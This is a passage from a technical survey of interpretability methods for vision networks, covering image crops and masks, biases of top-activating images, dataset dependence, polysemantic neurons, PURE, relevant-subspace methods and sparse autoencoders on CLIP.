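Cropping an image to a convolutional neuron's full receptive field keeps everything that affected its activation, but tighter boxes and masks can remove some of it. Bai and colleagues draw a box around each region above Otsu's threshold and crop the image to the largest boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with earlier ones. They found that these crops alone could produce vague or misleading descriptions. The crops for one neuron in an early layer suggested only "blue", while the uncropped images suggested "aquatic". For a neuron in a later layer, the crops were so narrow that captioning software misdescribed them, and whole images made it clearer that the theme was dogs. Bai and colleagues therefore use both crops and whole images. They say that FALCON, an earlier method that relies on crops alone, tends to miss themes that involve the whole image.

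The argument is convincing for the dog neuron but doubtful for the blue one. In the blue neuron's early layer, receptive fields in the ResNets that Bai and colleagues studied are at most 43 pixels wide, which is too small to cover an underwater scene. "Blue" is probably the better description of what activates the neuron. Whole images would suggest "aquatic" even if the neuron responded only to blue, because photographs with a lot of blue often show water. The added context may therefore reintroduce the error that cropping is meant to prevent. Context is most useful in late layers, where the component itself has access to it.

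Crops can also mislead when the analyst ranks images by one score and positions the crop by another. For channel 55 of the bird classifier, a crop around the activation peak could show green leaves, while one around the relevance peak would show the bird's yellow feathers. If the analyst ranks images by relevance but crops around the activation peak, the crop may show a part of the photograph that contributed little to its high rank. The same applies to the mask, so the caption needs to state whether its heat map started from the channel or from the class.

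Achtibat and colleagues crop around a single position even when they rank images by the sum over all positions. This matters little if the feature is a texture such as water, since all parts of it look similar. But if a channel is active on two different things in one photograph, the crop may show only one of them, although both contributed to the sum.

### Passing the crop back through the network

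The most direct check is to give the network only the visible region of the image and measure the channel's activation again. If the highest activation was 10 on the original photograph and is 8 with the mask, the visible region contains most of what activates the channel. If it drops to 2, the mask has hidden something important. Repeating the measurement with random regions of the same size would show whether almost any part of the photograph would have done as well. Hiding the originally visible region and showing the rest tests whether the channel depended on that region.

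Cropping an image to a neuron's full receptive field leaves the neuron's activation exactly the same if the crop stays in its original place, because no pixel outside the crop can affect the neuron. Checking the activation is informative for masks, tighter boxes and transformers, where the result is not known in advance.

Masking part of an image requires choosing what to put in place of the missing pixels. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier method, ACE, which cuts irregular segments out of images and fills the surrounding area with a constant value. The paper objects that the fill can introduce artefacts, since the network may respond to the artificial outline or to the fill itself. CRAFT instead takes random rectangular crops and enlarges each one to the network's input size, so there is nothing to fill. Modern networks often train on crops, so such inputs are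 fairly normal for them.

CRAFT crops images before it looks for patterns in the network's activations, whereas CRP starts from one position in a photograph and cuts away the rest. CRAFT takes crops from images that the network assigned to one class, passes them through the network and averages each channel's activation over all positions. It then approximates each crop's activations as a sum of a few patterns with non-negative weights, where each pattern is a combination of channels. To illustrate a pattern, it displays the crops that have the highest weights for it. In one example, Fel and colleagues use CRAFT to explain why a ResNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". They interpret the two most influential patterns as dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

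CRAFT ranks each crop using the activations that the crop itself produces, so every crop it displays has passed a version of the direct check. A CRP crop may not pass that check, because its rank comes from the whole photograph. However, CRAFT's crops are random rectangles that rarely fit a feature closely, so they may still contain background that a mask would have removed. CRAFT also computes heat maps to localise a pattern within a photograph.

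Bai and colleagues use the check in a similar way. They add their crops to the original photographs and rank all the images by the channel's average activation. A crop that leaves out what the channel responds to is unlikely to rank among the top images. But cropping can raise the average by itself, because the feature then covers more of the picture. If a feature covers a sixteenth of a photograph and all of the crop, the average can rise many times over while the highest activation stays the same. Comparing the highest activation before and after cropping would be a stricter test.

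Enlarging a crop also changes the size of everything in it. If the crop is a quarter as wide as the photograph, a dot becomes four times as wide, and a channel that detects fine dots may stop responding. *NeurFlow* (2025) uses about 2,500 crops per class, taken at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions with a half-overlapping sliding window. Small crops appeared more often among the top images of neurons in lower layers, and large crops among those of neurons in higher layers. The paper takes this as a sign that lower layers detect simpler features. That fits their small receptive fields, but a small crop is also more likely to contain a single uniform texture, which would activate a texture neuron at many positions. A better way to find the size of the feature itself is to keep the crop at its original size and place and fill the rest of the image in several ways, such as with grey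 or a blurred copy of the photograph.

### Regions for transformer components

Cropping around the most active patch is risky in a vision transformer because attention mixes information from the whole image. This is a particular problem for sparse autoencoders, which researchers often train on activation vectors from individual patches. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, samples these vectors at random. Each learned direction, usually called a feature, then has an activation at every patch, so highlighting the patches with the highest activation seems natural.

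Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give an example where cropping around the most active patch would mislead. They named one feature of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, "Despair". In one photograph, the feature was most active at a patch of bare floor, but AttnLRP traced that activation to pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. According to Han and colleagues, the feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A crop around the most active patch would show the floor, and a close crop around the pills would leave out the face. A mask could show both the pills and the face, provided that neither fell below the threshold.

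Kim and colleagues give a similar example, a feature for the number three. Its most active patches had no obvious theme, but the pixels responsible for those activations belonged to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Some features belong to the class token, an additional vector that gathers information about the whole image and has no position in it, so there is no most active patch to crop around. AttnLRP can still trace the activations of these features to pixels. For a class-token feature that responded to green images, AttnLRP marked green areas throughout the scene.

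To estimate how common the problem is, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the evidence found by attribution. They found few such features before layer 9, all belonging to the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The count also relies on the attribution being right, so an error in AttnLRP could make an ordinary feature appear to respond to something elsewhere.

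They therefore ran a version of the direct check. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches of the original photograph one by one, most important first, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Patches chosen by attribution restored it faster than patches chosen by the feature's own activation. AttnLRP gave the best results, ahead of Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates importance by hiding different combinations of patches) and plain gradients. Attribution also brought a modest improvement for features that were active in the right place. This is stronger evidence for attribution than its advantage when the most active patches contain only bare floor, because those patches are easy to beat.

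Han and colleagues called the method Causal Feature Explanation. In 2026 the same three researchers (Kim and colleagues) renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and described the marked pixels as attributional evidence. This more cautious wording is more accurate, because AttnLRP only estimates which patches mattered, and inserting them tests that estimate. The test inserts whole patches into a blank image, so it supports using attribution to choose patches, but it does not show how much of a convolutional channel's activation would survive a pixel mask with a 40% threshold.

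## When the top images misrepresent a component

Cropping and masking show which part of a reference image mattered, but not whether the image is typical. Someone who names a component from its top eight or twelve images describes its most extreme cases in one dataset. They may also pick out a feature that all the images share but that has no effect on the component.

### The extreme end of the range

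Suppose a channel responds to stripes, and an analyst runs the network on 10,000 photographs. This table uses invented numbers.

| Activation | Photographs | What most of them show | Average drop in class score without the channel | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | Zebras | 5 | 100 |
| 4 to 8 | 480 | Striped shirts | 2 | 960 |
| 0 to 4 | 9,500 | Nothing in common | 0.02 | 190 |

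Shirts account for 77% of this channel's total effect and zebras for 8%, but the top eight images all show zebras, so a viewer would probably call it a zebra channel. Although the channel matters more for a single zebra than for a single shirt, shirts are 24 times as common.

Ranking by relevance doesn't help in this example. If relevance matched the drop in score, the zebras would still come first, with a drop of 5 against 2 for the shirts. Shirts would come first only if the network recognised zebras mainly by other features, so that the drop for a zebra was, say, 0.5. RelMax therefore reduces the bias in some cases, but its images also come from the extreme end of a distribution. Separate rankings for the classes that rely most on the channel would help more, because one of those classes would probably be a kind of clothing.

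Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a real channel's effect comes from its top images. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the correct label. A channel's impact on an image is the average of these two changes. They then sorted ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from highest to lowest average activation of the channel and added up the absolute values of the impacts in that order.

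| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 15 images have, on average, almost nine times the impact of a typical image. But they make up only 0.03% of the dataset, so together they still account for very little of the total impact.

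The figures probably overstate the importance of low activations. A channel with the same activation on every photograph would carry no information about them, but setting it to zero could still change predictions throughout the dataset. In a later test of their descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng avoided this problem by using the channel's average activation as the baseline instead of zero. Even if the true share of the top 15 images were ten times as high, it would still be below 3%.

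Relying on the top images is a problem only if the less extreme images show something different. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of a channel's activations into eight equal intervals and counted the classes in each. One channel in the last block responded to birds at every level, although the kind of bird changed. Channel 136 responded most strongly to photographs of snow and skiing, but its lower activations came from dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images included snow in their descriptions of this channel but left out dogs.

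### Predicting less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can predict a component's behaviour from example images. Paid online workers saw the nine ImageNet images that activated a component most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images activated it more. When these two images also had extreme activations, the workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for all nine models in the study.

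For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, keeping the reference images the same. Accuracy had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, which is still far from the middle of the range, since only 10,000 images in a dataset of a million lie above it. The components that people had found easiest in the original test were not reliably easy in the repeated ones.

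The drop may occur because the less extreme images contain a fainter or smaller version of the same feature, or because they contain something else. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that these images should reflect the same kind of behaviour as the top ones, because a component's activations form one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. That isn't conclusive, because two groups of images with overlapping activations can also add up to a smooth distribution, as the snow and dog photographs of channel 136 might.

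### Sampling across activation levels

The natural remedy is to also show images from several lower levels of activation. How well this works depends on how the analyst divides the range. In the stripes example, three images from each row of the table would reveal the shirts. Three images from each tenth of the ranking would be less useful, because zebras and shirts together fill only half of the top tenth, and the other nine tenths have no theme.

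Relevance can help here if the analyst uses it to weight a random sample rather than to rank the images. Suppose the chance of drawing a photograph is proportional to the channel's relevance on it, and relevance again matches the drop in score. A sample of twelve would then contain about one zebra, nine shirts and two other photographs, which reflects the channel's typical role much better than twelve zebras do. Images with negative relevance would need a separate sample.

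The appendix of *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels components automatically, shows random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the most interpretable neurons of two ResNets. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only loosely related to the labels. Labels for colours fitted the wider samples better than labels for more complex things did.

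The paper attributes this partly to the dataset, which contains few images of each complex concept. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 photographs of each class. If a channel detected one class perfectly, only the top 0.1% of images could show that class, so at least 90% of its top 1% would show something else. Unrelated images at lower activation levels therefore don't prove that a component has a second meaning. The images need activation values beside them so that a viewer can see whether the component was moderately or barely active.

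Samples from many levels are also harder to summarise. Oikarinen and Weng describe an earlier method that explains five activation ranges separately, giving 15 concepts per neuron. Their own method represents a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. These sums predicted activations on new images better than single labels based on the top images. The extra concepts may explain some of that advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of wider sampling.

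Recent work still often uses top images as evidence. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to classify whether a neuron responds to one feature or several unrelated ones, based on its top 20 images and their activation maps. The researchers check whether the number of images affects the results, and they validate the classifications with a separate prediction task. Adding more top images is a weaker check than sampling across activation levels, because even 100 out of 50,000 images are only the top 0.2%, and a neuron like channel 136 could still be mistaken for a pure snow detector.

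People can also alter a model so that its top images or synthesised visualisations mislead viewers. Oikarinen and Weng hope that explanations covering the whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate. Ranking images by relevance isn't guaranteed to prevent this manipulation, because the relevance scores come from the same altered model.

### Dependence on the dataset

If the 10,000 photographs in the example had included no zebras, the same channel would have looked like a shirt detector. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) measured how the choice of images affects the highest activation found in CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. The maximum grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 images raised it about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

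The highest activations in the upper layers were also lower when all the images came from 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories than when the same number of images came from all categories. The top images from a narrow dataset could therefore rank far down in a broader one.

The choice of dataset can change what a component appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) gave an early demonstration of this in BERT, a language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer strongly suggested that it responded to song titles, or to their grammatical form. In a second dataset, with 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles and suggested a different meaning, though either set of top sentences would have been convincing by itself.

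According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in this study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. This is partly because BERT represents sentences from different datasets in different regions of its activation space. The regions are distinct enough for a simple classifier to tell which dataset a sentence came from. A neuron's value is one coordinate in that space, and the sentences with the highest value in one region may not resemble those with the highest value in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such analyses on several datasets.

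*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in vision. The paper used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with the 19,733 images of the ADE20k dataset and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 was labelled "washer" with ADE20k and "bicycle" with Pascal. Other neurons received similar labels both times, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

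Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether neurons with conflicting labels, such as neuron 239 with pool tables and horses, respond to both concepts. Usually, the label from one dataset scored below the method's threshold for a strong response in the other. They think the content of the datasets is a likely cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The labels may also contribute to the disagreement. Network Dissection can choose only concepts that people have marked in the dataset. If a neuron responded to green cloth and the dataset had labels for furniture but not for fabrics, "pool table" might be the best label available. Reference images aren't limited to a fixed set of labels, so a viewer could still notice the cloth. But reference images can't show anything missing from the photographs they are drawn from.

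Achtibat and colleagues encountered this limitation in the bird classifier from the Northern Flicker example. Its dataset consists almost entirely of birds, and the reference images for channels 10 and 130 often showed whole birds of the same species. Such birds share many colours, patterns and shapes, any of which the channel could be responding to. When they added ImageNet photographs, the top images became more varied and the common feature was easier to see. Channel 10 responded to a red spot, and channel 130 to dots about three pixels wide.

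The researchers had ranked these images by relevance from the start, so RelMax had not solved the problem. It still depends on the dataset because it can select only from the photographs available. Adding unfamiliar photographs makes relevance harder to interpret, because the classifier's outputs are all bird species. A photograph of a ladybird might rank highly for channel 10 because its red shell counts as evidence for some species of woodpecker. That would help identify the feature, but it wouldn't show how the network uses the channel on birds.

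Extending the dataset might clarify other components too. For a photograph of a Gray Catbird, several of the most relevant channels had reference images with no clear theme. Achtibat and colleagues think this was probably because the images showed only birds. Adding other photographs would test whether that is the reason or whether these channels have no single theme. The researchers also warn that too much variety can hide a common feature.

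Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend the opposite, a dataset similar to the one the model trained on. Images that resemble the training data are better for showing what a component does in normal use, while unfamiliar images can separate features that normally occur together. Showing the two sets side by side, with their sources labelled, would serve both purposes.

### Shared features and causes

Even a large and varied dataset may contain features that rarely appear separately. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that it is often unclear which feature of an image activates a neuron. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dogs' eyes. Photographs that show a dog's eye usually show the rest of its face, so the top images alone may not reveal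 which of the two activates the neuron.

A mask can help distinguish features that cover different pixels. If it leaves only the eye visible, that is evidence that the component isn't detecting the face. But a mask, like a heat map, can't show whether the component responds to the eye's colour or its shape.

Ranking by relevance has the same limit. It can make the confusion worse when the analyst fixes a class, because eight photographs of hens share many features and don't show which one the component responds to. Comparing several classes reduces the problem, as it did for the red channel in VGG-16.

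Changing one property at a time is a more direct test. Suppose a channel's top images all show round black eyes. An experimenter edits one of the photographs to show every combination of two eye colours and two eye shapes, and records the channel's activation for each version. These numbers are again invented.

| | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 |

Changing the colour lowers the activation by 6, and changing the shape lowers it by 1. So the channel responds mainly to the colour, at least in this photograph, even though every top image also shows something round. If the round black eye gave an activation of 8 and the other three versions gave 1, the channel would respond strongly only when both properties were present.

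The uniform patches that Achtibat and colleagues used for channels 38 and 55 of the bird classifier were a test of this kind. Such patches suit a first layer, but testing higher layers requires more realistic pictures. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) presents a tool in which the user edits a computer-generated scene while the activation maps update. In one example, rotating a textured race car strongly changed the activations of two neurons. It was still the same car, whereas two real photographs of cars would differ in many ways besides rotation. However, generated scenes may look unlike the network's training images, and a result for one car may not hold for others.

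Covering part of a photograph is a simpler edit, which Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2021 to test what people learn from reference images. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and had to choose the copy that activated it more.

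Participants chose correctly in about two thirds of the trials with real photographs as references and in 60% without references. Guessing would give 50%. Synthetic images did about as well as photographs. The gain of six or seven percentage points is modest given that the test was fairly easy. The photographs were among the most strongly activating ones, and the squares were in the positions that differed most.

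One group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which is similar to a CRP mask. They did no better than people who saw ordinary photographs. This result is discouraging for masks, but they may still help, because the clear patch was much coarser than a mask from a heat map and the researchers had chosen all the photographs by activation. Repeating the experiment with CRP's masks, and with both ActMax and RelMax images, would show whether either change helps people predict the effect of an edit.

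Another approach is to write down what the top images seem to share and generate new images from that description. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for visual neurons in monkeys, basing each description on the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least. It then tests whether the new images reach the upper tail of the neuron's responses, with random natural images as the comparison. This comparison is demanding, but the paper acknowledges that new images can reach the tail and still activate the neuron less than the 15 top images did. This could mean that the description leaves out part of what made the top images effective.

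A wrong description can also pass this test. According to the paper, vision-language models tend to describe objects and types of scene, and often leave out the geometric properties that drive many neurons in the earlier visual areas. In the stripes example, a model might describe the top images as "zebras". Generated zebras would also have stripes, so they would activate the channel and seem to confirm the description. Generating a zebra without stripes and a sofa with stripes would test whether the channel responds to zebras or to stripes. If only the sofa activated the channel, the description should be "stripes".

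## Components with several meanings, and meanings spread over several components

Naming a component "stripes" is useful only if the component responds to nothing else. It also helps if no other component responds to stripes, because the network may use the two components differently. Trained networks often meet neither condition.

### Several forms of one concept, or several concepts

A multifaceted neuron responds to different-looking examples of one concept. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to apples, whose reference images might show red, green and yellow apples, some whole and some cut in half. If a neuron responds to things that have no concept in common, it is polysemantic. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) shows a ResNet neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes.

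The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Another neuron in the same study responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, and it seems to have two meanings until one notices that both are triangular. Achtibat and colleagues call channel 350 of VGG-16 polysemantic because it responds to cars and coarse patterns, but these might also share a feature that nobody has noticed.

Relevance scores are harder to interpret for neurons with several meanings. If the apple neuron has high relevance, the network probably used something about an apple, but when the dog-and-maze neuron does, the score alone doesn't show which meaning was involved. A conditional heat map can show which it was in one photograph by marking the dog or the maze.

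A short list of top images can hide the second meaning. Suppose 100 images strongly activate the neuron, 80 of dogs and 20 of mazes. If dogs activate it slightly more than mazes do, the top eight images will all show dogs. Even eight images drawn at random from the 100 would include no maze about 16% of the time. Ranking by relevance for a dog class would also leave out the mazes. Separate rankings for several classes would reveal them only if one of those classes depends on mazes.

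Achtibat and colleagues describe an earlier remedy that sorts the images into groups by their activations and shows examples from each group. This makes the second meaning easier to find but doesn't show which meanings the network uses in practice. They rank images by relevance partly for this reason.

Estimates differ on how common polysemantic components are. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found them rare in networks trained on ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues examined the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. They divided each neuron's top images into two groups and measured how much more alike the images were within a group than between groups. This difference was small for most neurons but larger for a few hundred, which suggests that at least a tenth of the layer's neurons have more than one meaning. Of five neurons picked at random, three looked polysemantic.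 Five is too few for an estimate, but an analyst who studies dozens of components should expect to find some that are polysemantic.

### Channels that respond alike but serve different classes

The opposite problem arises when several channels seem to share one meaning. To find such groups, Achtibat and colleagues compare channels by their activations. Let z_q(x) be the list of channel q's activations at all positions in image x, after the ReLU. The similarity of channels q and p on the k reference images of channel q is

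cos_qp = (1/k) · Σ z_q(x) · z_p(x) / (‖z_q(x)‖ ‖z_p(x)‖)

where the sum runs over those k images. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if the channels have the same pattern of activations across the image, and 0 if they are never active at the same position. Channel p has its own reference images, on which the result may differ, so the final similarity is the average of both directions:

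ρ_qp = ½ (cos_qp + cos_pq)

For example, a channel for cats' ears and a channel for triangles might have a similarity of 0.8 on the ear channel's images, because most cats' ears are triangular. The similarity might be only 0.2 on the triangle channel's images, which also include roofs and road signs. The average would then be 0.5.

The cosine similarity does not depend on the overall strength of the activations. If an image gives one channel the values (4, 2, 0, 0) and another the values (2, 1, 0, 0), their similarity is 1, although the first channel is twice as active. The similarity also does not reflect how later layers use the activations. If the score for a class adds the first channel and subtracts the second, the two channels have opposite effects on the class despite their similarity of 1.

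The four button and key channels mentioned earlier are a real case of this kind. Achtibat and colleagues found them in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by computing the similarities from 40 reference images per channel and drawing a map with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in two dimensions. Channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 formed part of a cluster whose reference images showed keys, buttons and roofing shingles. The four channels might have encoded one concept jointly, duplicated one another, or helped to tell similar objects apart. To find out, the researchers compared the channels' relevance on photographs of a remote control and a laptop:

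| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

Merging the four into one "button" component would have partly cancelled their positive and negative relevances, hiding how the network tells the two devices apart.

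The signs are fairly trustworthy because relevance in this layer has not yet passed through the z-plus rule. Switching off channel 357 would still be a useful direct test. If the signs are right, this should lower the score for "laptop" on the laptop and raise the score for "remote control" on the remote control.

A second cluster, for the legs of dogs and other animals, is harder to interpret. From the reference images, Achtibat and colleagues sorted its four channels by fur:

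| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Bright fur | Channel 328 | Channel 282 |
| Darker fur | Channel 139 | Channel 359 |

On a photograph of a short-haired, bright dog, channels 328 and 282 were strongly relevant, which fits the table reasonably well. On a photograph of a brown, long-haired dog, the researchers report strong use of channels 282 and 359, both of which they had associated with short hair, rather than the expected channel 139. Either the names are inaccurate or the network uses the channels in ways the names don't suggest. Either way, knowing what the channels respond to was not enough to predict which of them the network would rely on.

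A t-SNE map of channels can distort the distances between them, as Achtibat and colleagues note, so the similarities themselves are more reliable than positions on the map. For example, one chain of six channels runs from waves through turquoise water and corals to grass and sand. This looks like a gradual change of meaning, but the distances along the chain may be distorted.

### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

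Dreyer and colleagues' method, PURE, splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons. It assumes that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of lower-layer neurons that produce the activation. For example, dogs and mazes may both activate a neuron strongly, but the activation should come from fur detectors for dogs and line detectors for mazes.

The input is a trained network, one of its neurons and a set of images. The procedure is as follows:

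1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. The contribution is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the studied neuron's activation changes with it.
3. Treat each image's contributions as a vector and group the vectors with k-means, which finds a chosen number of clusters and the average vector, or centroid, of each. Every centroid defines a virtual neuron.
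4. For a new image, calculate the same vector and assign the image to the virtual neuron with the closest centroid.

An earlier method groups the images by a layer's activations instead of by contributions to one neuron. The difference shows in an invented example where the studied neuron adds two lower-layer features, fur and lines, and ignores a third, grass.

| Image | Activations (fur, lines, grass) | Contributions to the neuron |
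|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (8, 0, 15) | (8, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (9, 0, 0) | (9, 0, 0) |
| Hedge maze on grass | (0, 8, 15) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Printed maze | (0, 9, 0) | (0, 9, 0) |

The dog on grass is closer in activation to the hedge maze (distance 11.3) than to the other dog (15.0), so clustering by activation separates images with grass from images without it. The two dogs are only 1 apart in contribution, and clustering by contribution separates dogs from mazes. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar problem in a real neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Aeroplanes and boats in the photographs made the activations differ, although the neuron was not responding to them.

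The PURE paper tested its method on the penultimate layers of three ResNets. It cropped the top images to the relevant region and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. On all three networks, PURE separated the crops into more distinct groups than activation-based clustering did, with two, three, four or five clusters. Its results came close to those from clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a large image model used as the ideal for visual separation. Differences between the images' contribution vectors also matched the CLIP similarities better than differences in activations did.

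The test is biased because it compares crops by their CLIP embeddings, not by how the network under study processes them. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs' ears in separate groups, so a method that correctly grouped them together as triangles would have scored worse. Dreyer and colleagues point this out and suggest tests with human viewers or in controlled settings.

PURE has other weaknesses. The analyst must choose the number of clusters, and k-means always returns that number, even for a neuron with a single meaning. With two clusters, PURE could not properly separate the meanings of a neuron that seemed to have three. When many of the top images belonged to one class, such as "lacewing", the images of that class sometimes formed their own cluster, regardless of what the neuron was responding to.

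PURE also can't tell a polysemantic neuron from a multifaceted one. Red and green apples probably activate an apple neuron through different colour channels, so PURE could split them as readily as dogs and mazes. In one of the study's examples, it divided a neuron for white spots into spots on dark round objects and spots on birds' wings. This detail can be useful, but it doesn't mean the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

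PURE requires an additional backward pass for each image and neuron, which stops one layer below the neuron. With 100 images for each of 2,048 neurons, that is 204,800 short passes. Dreyer and colleagues describe this as slightly more demanding than activation-based clustering. It takes less computation than the DINOv2 comparison, which needs the crops and another large model. Because PURE starts from the 100 most activating images, it misses any meaning that appears only at lower activations.

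### Searching for relevant directions

PURE works on one neuron at a time, so it can't recover a meaning that is spread over several neurons. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for new components among all the directions in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of channels, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions.

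One method inserts a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new coordinates and then back, so the network's output doesn't change. An analyst can stop the backward pass between the two rotations and read the relevance of each new coordinate. CRP can then mask these coordinates the same way it masks channels.

The method needs two vectors for each image. The activation vector a holds the activations of the layer. The context vector c holds each component's relevance divided by its activation, and describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. The relevance of a direction u of length 1 is

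R_u = (u · a)(u · c)

In the small network used earlier, units A and B both had an activation of 3 and relevances of 6 and 3, so a = (3, 3) and c = (2, 1). The direction that weights A and B equally, (1, 1)/√2, has an activation of 6/√2 and a context value of 3/√2, so its relevance is 9, the whole output. The direction at right angles, (1, −1)/√2, has an activation of 0 and therefore no relevance. For this input, a single direction contributes the 9 that had appeared to come from two components.

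Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to choose the directions. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of images, such as all images of one class. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, but the network may not use those directions. For example, if a photograph's brightness changes many activations but doesn't affect the class score, principal component analysis may select brightness, while PRCA assigns it no relevance.

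The second, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), looks for several subspaces that capture distinct parts of the decision. In one example, it divided a VGG-16's score for "basketball" into four subspaces, whose heat maps marked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Under certain assumptions about the attribution method, the four maps add up to the ordinary heat map, as CRP's maps for individual channels do.

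Chormai and colleagues report that their explanations captured the visual patterns behind a prediction more distinctly than the baselines did. The explanations are also shorter, since the decomposition in the basketball example has four parts and the layer has 512 channels. But the analyst chooses the number of subspaces, so having four doesn't show that the network has four separate strategies.

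Collecting the vectors takes a forward and a backward pass per image. For PRCA, the remaining calculation is small, since linear algebra gives the best subspace directly from a matrix with one row and one column per channel. A larger drawback is that subspaces found for "basketball" may be unsuitable for "volleyball", so a study of many classes may need many sets of reference images. The context vectors also depend on LRP, an attribution method, so any fault in its scores affects the choice of directions.

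Negative relevance can also distort the result. Suppose a keyboard channel has an activation of 5 and a context value of 1, and a round-button channel has an activation of 2 and a context value of −1. The class score is 5 − 2 = 3. If all images resemble this one, the most relevant direction has a relevance of about 5.3, and the direction perpendicular to it has about −2.3. The first direction seems to contribute more than the entire score because the search has moved as much negative relevance as possible into the second.

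### Learning a larger set of components

Using directions at right angles also limits their number to the number of channels in the layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by giving them overlapping directions. A single channel then contributes to many features and looks polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features by learning a larger set of components, only a few of which are active at a time.

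*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies them to CLIP. The input is a large collection of activation vectors v from one layer, without labels. An encoder turns each vector into a longer list of activations φ(v), and a decoder tries to rebuild v from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁

where v̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the list, which pushes most of its entries to zero. The main experiments instead fix the number of active entries at about 20 per vector. They also include a "Matryoshka" version, in which the first few components have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the first components to capture broad features.

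After training, an analyst can treat each entry of the list as a component and rank images by it. The paper scores how closely a component focuses on one thing. It uses DINOv2 to measure the similarity of every pair of images in a large set, then averages these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the component. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which would put the score of any rarely active component near zero. The reported scores make sense only if the calculation divides by the total weight, as a weighted average should. A score near 1 then means that the images activating the component are almost identical.

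For layer 17 of CLIP, the highest scores were:

| Components, relative to the layer's own number | Standard version | Matryoshka version |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 4 times | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 16 times | 0.93 | 0.96 |
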